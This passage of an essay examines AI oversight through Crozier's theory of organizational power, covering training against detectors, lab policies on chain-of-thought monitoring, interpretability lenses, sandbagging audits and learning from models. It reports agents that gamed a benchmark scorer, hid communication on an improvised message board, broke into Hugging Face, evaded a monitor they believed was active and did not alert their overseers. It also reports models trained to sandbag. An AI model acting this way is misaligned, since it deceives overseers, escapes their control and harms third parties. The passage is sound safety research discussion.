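If the developer uses the detector only as a check and discards every variant it flags, 910 variants remain, and ten of them cheat. The check reduces the share of variants that cheat from 10 percent to 1.1 percent.

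Now suppose the developer makes the detector part of the score. Honest work earns 1 point and cheating that the detector catches earns 0. Cheating that it misses earns 2, because to the developer it looks like unusually good work. In each round, every variant leaves copies in proportion to its score. The caught cheats disappear in the first round and the honest variants stay at 900, but the unseen cheats double every time. If *r* is the score for unseen cheating, their share after *n* rounds is

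$$\frac{10\,r^n}{900 + 10\,r^n}$$

With *r* at 2, there are 1,280 unseen cheats after seven rounds, or 59 percent of all variants. They almost disappear when *r* is 0.5.

| Rounds of training | Unseen cheats among variants that pass, if unseen cheating scores 2 | The same, if unseen cheating scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (check only) | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 26% | 0.03% |
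| 7 | 59% | under 0.01% |

The developer can't use the detector to tell these two outcomes apart, because in both cases it flags 9 percent of the variants at the start and none after the first round.

The unseen cheats multiply because they score 2, and they would do so without the detector, so the detector is not responsible for the whole result. Suppose the developer left the detector out of the score, so that all 100 cheats doubled in every round. After seven rounds, 12,800 of 13,700 variants would be cheating, or 93 percent. If the developer then discarded the cheats that the detector catches, 900 honest variants and 1,280 unseen cheats would remain, the same mixture as before.

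The difference is how much the developer finds out. A detector kept out of training would flag 84 percent of the variants at the end, so the developer would realize that the scoring rewards cheating, correct the scoring and start again. If the detector were part of the score, it would flag nothing, and the developer would probably release the model.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, an online post, puts the argument in terms of natural selection. It adds that further training keeps producing new bad behaviours, which the example leaves out. If the developer removes the ones that inspection finds each time, those left after many rounds will be the ones that no technique in use can detect. The post suggests that training on inspection results just once may be different, and in the example one round raises the unseen cheats only from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. It also proposes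 that companies run their evaluations on the version from before such training and keep that version as widely available as the new one. Those evaluations would still show which habits the new version may have inherited, but not which ones it still has.

The 0.5 column shows that training on a detector doesn't always go wrong. That result is hard to achieve because a developer can't penalize cheating that nobody sees. A developer can, however, build tasks in which cheating gains nothing. After staff tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks to discourage destructive shortcuts and actions beyond what the user had authorized. These tasks reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the job, because rewarding completion could have encouraged the model to misbehave more covertly.

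### A secret that nobody keeps

The maintenance men in the tobacco monopoly deliberately guarded their advantage. They knew what the director couldn't check, and they stood to lose if he learned to check it. The unseen cheats in the example are in the majority because the scoring made them more common, not because they know what the inspection misses or are trying to protect anything.

An overseer who looks for a guilty intention may therefore find none. When Claude Opus 4.6 planted a security flaw, the Jacobian lens could show the word "fake" because the model was representing its own deception. A habit left over from selection may involve no such thought. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* raises the related possibility of misbehaviour escaping the lens once a model has practised it enough. Such a model could truthfully deny hiding anything and still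 mislead its overseer.

The overseer is better off than Crozier's director in another respect. The maintenance men could strike to defend their advantage, but nobody will defend a habit that arose by selection, so the overseer can change the scoring and train again. In Crozier and Friedberg's terms, this uncertainty is artificial, because the overseer's own rule produced it and the overseer can withdraw that rule. Increasing the penalty for cheating while keeping the same detector won't work, however, because the cheats it misses are never penalized.

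Selection and purpose can also occur together. A model that recognized that it was being trained, as models sometimes recognize tests, might behave well only during training. The overseer would then need to know which of the two was causing the behavior before choosing a remedy.

### Keeping the detector out of training

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is the best-known case for strictly separating inspection from training. He wants developers to train only on a model's outputs, and never on the technique they use to detect misbehavior. If they break this rule, he expects them to lose their ability to monitor the model "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on".

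*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that shows what the rule protects. It used a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The lens researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and made its answers begin with "I". At that word, terms such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often in the lens, though less often than before the safety training. A comparison model without the bad training showed almost none of these terms. Because nobody had trained the model against the lens, both the terms' presence and their near-absence in the comparison model were informative.

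In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against monitoring of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions. First, it had used filters with access to written reasoning to select some training examples from earlier models' transcripts. Second, because of a technical error, the programs that compute rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of the episodes of reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model tries tasks and receives scores. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or reasoning without writing things down.

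Anthropic models its approach on how machine-learning researchers split their data into one set for training, another for choosing among versions, and a test set for measuring the result. It treats its outer layer of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, audits, and monitoring of the model in use, as the test set. When this layer reveals a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that recreates it and use that evaluation to test fixes. They take the training data for the fix from another source.

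Anthropic acknowledges that some information from the test set still gets into training. If a developer tries twenty remedies and keeps the one after which the audits find nothing, it has selected for a model that passes the audits, even if audit results were never automatically converted into a score. To guard against this, Anthropic looks for the root cause of subtler problems before correcting them. For blackmail, this took several months, and the new training data were very unlike the blackmail test. The company has left some other problems uncorrected, including whistleblowing by its models, because it hasn't done the same analysis for them. The drawback of this policy is that an overseer sometimes has to delay fixing a known problem to keep a detector informative.

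OpenAI has a narrower policy. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the company aims to avoid strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought, so that they stay informative and readable. This policy covers written reasoning, not activations, and the words "aims" and "strong" allow for some direct pressure. OpenAI has also committed to reporting how well monitors can predict its models' behaviour from their reasoning, for as long as such monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. These reports would give outsiders a chance to notice if the reasoning became less informative.

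Both companies have broken their own rule by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that it graded some models' chains of thought during training, though not GPT-5.5's. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that strong enough training pressure on the chain of thought would reduce monitorability.

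More than once, Anthropic thought it had removed almost all the leaks of reasoning in training, and then found more. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's August 2026 figures for the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning: 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, and 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than April's 8 percent, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic believes the leaks substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning.

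It is hard to say how much damage a leak of a given size does. OpenAI saw no clear effect. Anthropic apparently saw one in Mythos Preview, but that model differed from earlier ones in many other ways. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes a criticism that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process once it noticed the error in Opus 4.6, so that the same thing couldn't happen again, and that riskier models will need much more care. The criticism seems right, and someone who read only the policy wouldn't learn how hard it has been to follow.

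### The case for training on internals

All of these accidents involved written reasoning. Training on activations would go further, and Nanda thinks researchers should at least study its effects. He wrote *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) partly in reply to critics of Goodfire, an interpretability company that has invested in the idea.

Developers can specify some of what they want from a model more easily by its internals than by its conduct. A good answer looks the same whether the model gave it for the right reason or only because it detected that it was being observed. If developers can reward only the answer, they reward it in both cases. Nanda also objects to the current convention that training on a model's outputs is fine, training on its chain of thought is bad, and training on its activations is not worth the trouble. All training pushes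 a model towards some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, so he sees no fundamental reason to treat the three differently. He thinks the convention should depend on facts that nobody has established yet.

Nanda expects the technique to work best when it doesn't work against the rest of training. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to a good score. If a model can do well only by getting around the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if a good way to do the task is almost as easy, a fairly weak intervention may be enough to make the model learn that way instead. Much the same condition applied in the example of the thousand variants, where the outcome depended on whether unseen cheating scored higher or lower than honest work. Nanda reports that earlier research he took part in had some success with this approach.

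Nanda worries mostly about what such training would do to the inspection tools. He is more concerned about developers retraining a probe throughout training than about them leaving it fixed, because he guesses that a new probe would probably still work after training against a fixed one. He is also more concerned about developers using internals to make a model honest than to improve its programming style, because training for honesty this way might damage their ability to detect deception in general. He calls these intuitions and wants someone to test them.

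The main objection in the comments was that interpretability has to be kept out of training so that it can serve as a test of alignment. Nanda answered that nobody had yet shown it to be a good test. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. But he was writing in early 2026, before Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, and the better such tools become, the more a developer stands to lose by training on their results and making them unreliable.

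Nanda would be very surprised if a leading developer trained on activations in the near future, because doing so would complicate an expensive and delicate process. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days' work at most. If the commenter is right, only developers' policies prevent it. Another argument in the same discussion is that reward models are practically probes on a last layer and have not obviously harmed interpretability. The comparison is loose, because a reward model usually uses its own activations, not those of the model being trained.

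*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends training on inspection results only for designs in which the training signal can't directly create new content in the part of the system that holds the beliefs. Today's language models have no such separate part, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together.

### Training a model on what it would say if asked

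The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens found a way to change a model's internals without scoring the model on any reading of them. Their earlier results suggested that a model reasons with concepts it could put into words. If so, changing what a model would say about a situation if asked should also change how it acts there when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports their test of this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5.

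The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's training tasks, let the model start on each, and interrupted it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, and in others it was in a position where it might. They then added a question, such as what the most honest thing to do right now would be. To get good answers for training, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying them to the task. In one case the model had silenced a failing test by making a function always return "false", and in its reflection it described this as deceptive.

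The researchers removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflections without them. They computed the error only on the reflections, so the training never rewarded better conduct in the task itself. They did not use the lens in this training.

They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent looked for software bugs, found none, and made one up by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report. The second test used 100 sets of instructions that gave the model a professional role with a hidden dishonest aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. A user then asked an innocent question. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication or disclosing the hidden aim) to 1 (full deception).

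| Model | Made-up bugs | Hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After the training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before the training, with ethics-related vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After the training, with ethics-related vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Most of the improvement on the made-up bugs came from reports that now stated the truth outright, where previously a careful reader could only infer it. On the hidden aims, the model refused the instruction and told the user about it much more often.

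After the training, the lens also showed more words like "ethical", "honestly" and "truth". This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had taught the model to write paragraphs about honesty and the lens detects what a model is disposed to say. The words might have appeared even if the model's behavior had stayed the same. The last two rows of the table give stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the vectors for these words, the trained model lost nearly all of its improvement on the made-up bugs, while the untrained model did no worse than before. On the hidden aims, the trained model lost only part of its improvement and the untrained model also got worse, so some of the damage there did not come from undoing the training.

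Anthropic says that training a model in what to say has shaped what it thinks, which is a fair description for one small model and two tests of honesty. The experiment gives some support to both sides of the argument, since it improved the model's internals without using the lens in the score. An overseer should still be careful with the lens afterwards. The model is now disposed to say "honest", so seeing that word in the lens is no longer much evidence that the model is being honest. A separate test is needed to find out whether "fake" would still appear when the model deceives someone.

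## Can people learn what a model knows by inspecting it?

Catching a model in a lie doesn't help much if the overseer can't do the model's work. Crozier writes that only the maintenance workers in the tobacco monopoly knew how to deal with a breakdown. They would have lost this position if the supervisors or the machine operators had learned to do repairs.

The learner wouldn't have to become as good as the expert to reduce the expert's power. In the earlier example, the mechanic's cooperation was worth 20,000 because he could repair the machine two days faster than the outsider. Suppose the director learns enough from reading the mechanic's mind to do the repair himself in a day and a half. The mechanic then saves the factory only half a day, so his cooperation is worth 5,000. So whether inspection reduces the power that comes from being needed depends on whether it can pass on a skill.

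### Reading an answer without learning to find it

Anthropic reports that when Claude reads the raw letters of a protein sequence, the Jacobian lens shows the protein's biological function. A biologist who sees this reading learns what the protein does, if the model is right. She doesn't learn which parts of the sequence the model relied on or how to recognize such a protein herself, so she will need the model again for the next one. The reading would be valuable if she suspected the model of lying about the protein, but otherwise she could get the same answer by asking it.

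The lens may be least useful for the skills a model has practised most. Writing in Spanish, for example, did not depend on the word the lens was reading. Much human expertise is also hard to put into words, and people pass it on by example, as the maintenance men did. It seems natural to try teaching people a model's skills by example too.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best direct test of this used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, which guides a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network represented many concepts that human players already used, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge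 gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. In such positions, the right move probably depends on something the program learned late in training. For each one they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some that it had explored and rated lower. They then searched for a vector *v* that satisfied

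$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ is the activation at some point in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. As in a probe, the sum *v·z* should measure how strongly a position shows the concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that fit, the method favours those with few nonzero entries, because they are more likely to represent a single idea. Nobody has to label any positions, because AlphaZero's preferences replace the labels.

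This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers narrowed down with two tests. In the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training improved the early version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. In the second, they tried to rebuild each remaining concept's vector, once from activations produced by AlphaZero's games and once from those produced by human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent.

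Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests. Many of the rejected candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the pass rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, different ones for each player. They first attempted four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

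| Grandmaster | Solved before the lessons | Solved after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle a grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

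Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, since four players are too few for firm conclusions. The new puzzles may also have been easier for some players. A more serious problem is that seeing a few of AlphaZero's strange solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with professional players, who already search for hidden ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied random examples of AlphaZero's play could have shown whether this happened, but the researchers made that comparison only for the early version of AlphaZero.

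If the players learned only a general habit, they could have picked it up from AlphaZero's published games, which chess players had been studying for years without access to the network. Even if they learned the specific concepts, they learned them from AlphaZero's moves rather than by reading vectors. The researchers used the internals to choose the examples, and found it difficult to describe the concepts in words without oversimplifying them.

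After their lessons, four of the best players in the world still missed more than half the puzzles. They had probably learned something, but anyone who wants AlphaZero's move in a new position still has to run AlphaZero.

Another chess model gives some reason to expect that the most valuable knowledge is the hardest to translate. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Those layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or they may represent familiar ideas in a form that the tests missed.

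### Knowledge from scientific models

A scientist who wants to learn from a model has one advantage over the grandmasters, because she can test what she finds against the real world. Few scientists have tried to learn from models so far. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers mostly evaluate scientific models as predictors and seldom as sources of new concepts.

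The clearest success concerns Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. Pleiades can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers found out what the model was relying on. They expected to find methylation, a kind of chemical tag that earlier work had linked to the disease. Probes showed that the model's activations contained information about both methylation and fragment length. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to trace which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

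The researchers then built a classifier that works without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were most consistently useful. The classifier combines the 11 numbers into a probability of disease, using the same type of formula as a probe. The researchers developed it on 81 people from one Oxford study and tested it on 25 people from another group. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, where guessing would score 0.5. Classifiers that used only methylation, or only estimates of which cells the DNA came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54.

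If this holds up, a laboratory could run the test without the model. Crozier's provincial experts lost their power similarly, when better methods made their decisions routine. But with only 25 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the classifier could be excellent or barely better than chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. *Life Sciences*, Goodfire's overview of its work, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering such a model. That claim seems premature until studies of larger groups confirm the result. Prima Mente is running further studies, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN.

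The Pleiades researchers, like the chess researchers, learned from the model's internals where to look. Once they knew which measurement mattered, they used ordinary statistics rather than copying the model's method. This approach works well when much of a skill depends on one neglected fact, but less well when it depends on thousands of small ones.

In other cases researchers have found something in a model but can't use it without the model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, found a feature that responds to prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on a separate set of genomes. It identified the prophages clearly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 0.636, while a neural-network classifier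 based on the same model averaged 0.680. The feature is useful, but a biologist has to run Evo 2 to use it. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for such models, offers a similar tool but presents it as an initial step, not yet a validated tool for discovery.

A model may also predict well without containing anything that a person would recognize as an explanation. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews several attempts to learn science from models. Researchers who inspected protein models found binding sites and structural patterns that biologists already knew. In models of single cells, researchers found which genes tend to be active together but not which genes control which. In another study, models predicted the paths of planets accurately, but probes found no sign that they had learned Newton's laws, so even a perfect inspection of those models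 would not have revealed gravity. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*", and that developers who want explanations must encourage them during training.

If a model's skill consists of a huge number of small regularities, a complete and truthful account of it might be too long for anyone to learn. An overseer who hopes to stop depending on the model could then see all of its internals and still be unable to do its work.

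### Asking for work that anyone can check

An overseer who hasn't learned the skill or inspected the model can still ask for results that nobody has to take on trust. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they intended.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had worked on with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It came without a readable paper, but independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next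 day.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how their checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a week earlier: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's core. People have to understand the statement to answer the first question, but not the proof. Two of the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library announced their "full confidence" in the result (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). No existing way of reading Claude's activations could have provided comparable assurance.

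Number theorists can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem in their own work without consulting Claude. But they haven't yet learned from the proof how to prove the next theorem. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its $1 million prize because its rules require mathematicians to understand the proof as well as verify it (AIAIAI.FYI, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*, 2026). The hypothesis is settled whether or not anyone understands why it is true, so De Toffoli and Duede go too far in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* when they argue that a proof has to give people insight to count as one. But they are right that this insight is missing, and an overseer would need it to manage without the model.

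Mathematicians may still learn it from the proof itself. Alpöge says a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and he suspects that most of the argument is unnecessary. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes finding the right proof to replace the first one. Such work could teach people some of what went into the result without access to activations.

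It has already happened on a smaller scale. In August 2026, Anthropic described a more modest result that Claude had found while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as a paper, and Alpöge and a colleague studied the work to understand how it related to earlier mathematics, which gave them a chance to learn from it. Meanwhile, Claude and another staff member produced a version for Lean to check, which established that the result was correct.

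Very little work can be checked as well as a proof in Lean. No program can certify that a business plan is sound or that a contract covers every risk. Even with an excellent check, an overseer depends on whoever can do the work. The women in the tobacco factories could always tell whether a repair had succeeded by whether the machine ran, but they still had to wait for the maintenance man the next time it stopped.

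## Who holds the power that remains?

Being needed gives power to whoever can withhold what others need. The women in the tobacco factories depended on both the maintenance man and electricity. The maintenance man could get something in return because he could choose to take his time. The electricity company could have cut them off, so any bargaining power from their need for electricity belonged to the company. When people come to rely on a model, the power to withhold what they need may lie with the model itself, the people who interpret it, or the company that keeps its weights.

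### Can a model bargain?

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier treats the members of an organization as autonomous actors who each have a strategy and use whatever means they have to further their own privileges. The maintenance men had privileges to defend, colleagues who would still be there years later, protection from dismissal by the director, and the ability to strike, while a model has much less of this.

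A model has no job security, unlike the man in the tobacco factory whom the director didn't dare punish for a false diagnosis. An overseer can stop a running copy, restore an earlier version, retrain the model or buy another one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it.

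Models can refuse work, and their copies can do so together without the union that the maintenance men needed. All copies of a model have the same weights, so if one refuses a task, most of the others probably will too. But the overseer can change the weights. In the earlier example, the mechanic's refusal would cost the factory 20,000, because the outsider takes two days longer. Suppose the mechanic is a model and its overseer can train the refusal away in one day. The machine then runs again after two days instead of one, so the refusal costs only 10,000, and the model probably won't refuse again next month. If retraining took more than two days, the overseer would do better to call the outsider.

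It is harder to say whether models have aims of their own or can form a lasting group. The July incident is the best evidence so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

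About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

These agents formed something like a group. They developed conventions for claiming a task, vetoing a plan and, after a case of mistaken identity, signing messages cryptographically. Some acted as recruiters and pressed others to run experiments that might ruin the score of whoever ran them but would produce information for the rest. An agent's messages stayed on the board after its run ended, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme.

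Crozier expected peers to put strong pressure on each other wherever superiors can't interfere and each group is cut off from the others. The peer group then becomes the only force between the individual and the organization, and it punishes anyone who deviates. Something similar seems to have happened on the board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One noted that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue, partly because its peers were doing it.

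But the resemblance to the maintenance men has limits. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, not to get better terms from OpenAI. Whenever the reasoning METR read discussed altering records, the aim was to trick the scoring program rather than people. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of the loyalty.

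Unlike the maintenance men, the agents also misjudged what their overseer could see. They believed a scoring model would read their transcripts to find out how they had obtained each answer, and they put enormous effort into evading this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched the check on. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which METR later read.

For a few days, many running agents had a strategy in Crozier's sense, which doesn't require anyone to have planned it. They could pursue it because nobody was reading what they wrote. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Once OpenAI knew, the agents could not keep what they had gained. But the deactivated model was for research,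 and OpenAI had never meant to sell it. Switching off a model that thousands of businesses relied on would have been much harder.

### Working below one's ability

A worker who can't openly refuse may still do less than he could. When a model does this, it is called sandbagging. It would give the model some power if its overseer couldn't tell sandbagging from real inability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can tell the two apart. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password, which proved that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives,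 to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, they had a weaker model they knew was honest.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three honest models, so they would have done better by calling every model honest. They relied too much on the answers, in which the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes were more useful and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but double negatives could also trigger them.

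In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbaggers. This exposed the one they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. A higher score therefore didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

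An overseer who only wants the work done may not mind this, because the training restored the missing effort whether or not anyone could tell it was missing. A director, however, couldn't stop the mechanic from stalling by showing him one quick repair.

But somebody has to supply the correct answers, and training on tasks where the models weren't holding back did not work. In the experiment, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote the demonstrations. Nobody can write demonstrations for a task that no other model or person can do, and those are the tasks for which people need the model most.

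Taylor and colleagues add that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without being trained to. They also tested only a few models, on questions with clear right answers. Full performance would be harder to define for a task like writing a business plan.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a method that psychologists use on people who may be faking a memory problem. It needs neither training nor access to a model's internals. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 less than once in a thousand tries, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to pick options in certain positions in the list instead of avoiding the right answer. Always picking the first option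 gives a score of about 25, the same as guessing.

The paper calls sandbagging detection underdeveloped and notes that most methods recover a hidden ability without showing that the model was hiding it. It also cites earlier work in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to. Researchers have not yet shown how well their methods work on such models. Both of these studies, and the more recent *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), used models that researchers had told or trained to underperform.

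### The people and programs that read models

An overseer who can't interpret activations needs somebody who can. Crozier's experts kept their power as long as nobody could reduce their task to a routine, and much of interpretability isn't routine yet. Somebody has to choose the layer and the tokens, and decide how strong a reading must be to count as evidence. The investigators in the auditing game had probes that gave results in the right direction, but they struggled to calibrate and validate the probes and to explain the results, so they didn't know how far to trust them. A manager deciding whether to release one of those models would have depended on the investigators to interpret the numbers, much as the assistant director of the tobacco factory depended on the technical engineer.

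So far, interpretability researchers have not protected this position the way the maintenance men protected theirs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the code for training their autoencoders, trained autoencoders for popular open models, and a website where anyone can try them. This helps other people learn the work, but it also helps automate it. In their own audit experiment, an AI agent already did the investigating.

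Automating the reading takes some power away from human experts, but the overseer must then trust another model. The verbalizer that puts activations into words starts out as a copy of the model it describes. This helps because the copy has learned the same concepts as the original. But if the original tends to play down its own misconduct, the copy may start with the same tendency.

Training the verbalizer only partly corrects this. The penalty for an omission depends on how much of the variance the missing information explains, so a verbalizer could score well while leaving out what the overseer most wants to know, as in the earlier example of language and honesty. This worry is theoretical, and there is some evidence against it, since in several cases the verbalizer described deception that the original had not mentioned.

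AI auditors caused more concrete problems in METR's investigation. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed agents of their own. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of this output.

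The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to notice. One missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and given it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

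GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators thought that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. They needed the analysis agents and couldn't fully see what the agents were doing, which are the two conditions that gave the maintenance men their power.

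Rauba and colleagues expect this problem wherever one model supervises others. A supervising model can read for much longer than a person, but it tends to lose track of details in long texts. They argue that seeing a model's internal states wouldn't guarantee a correct inference about its intentions, in reply to the objection that AI systems will eventually observe one another completely.

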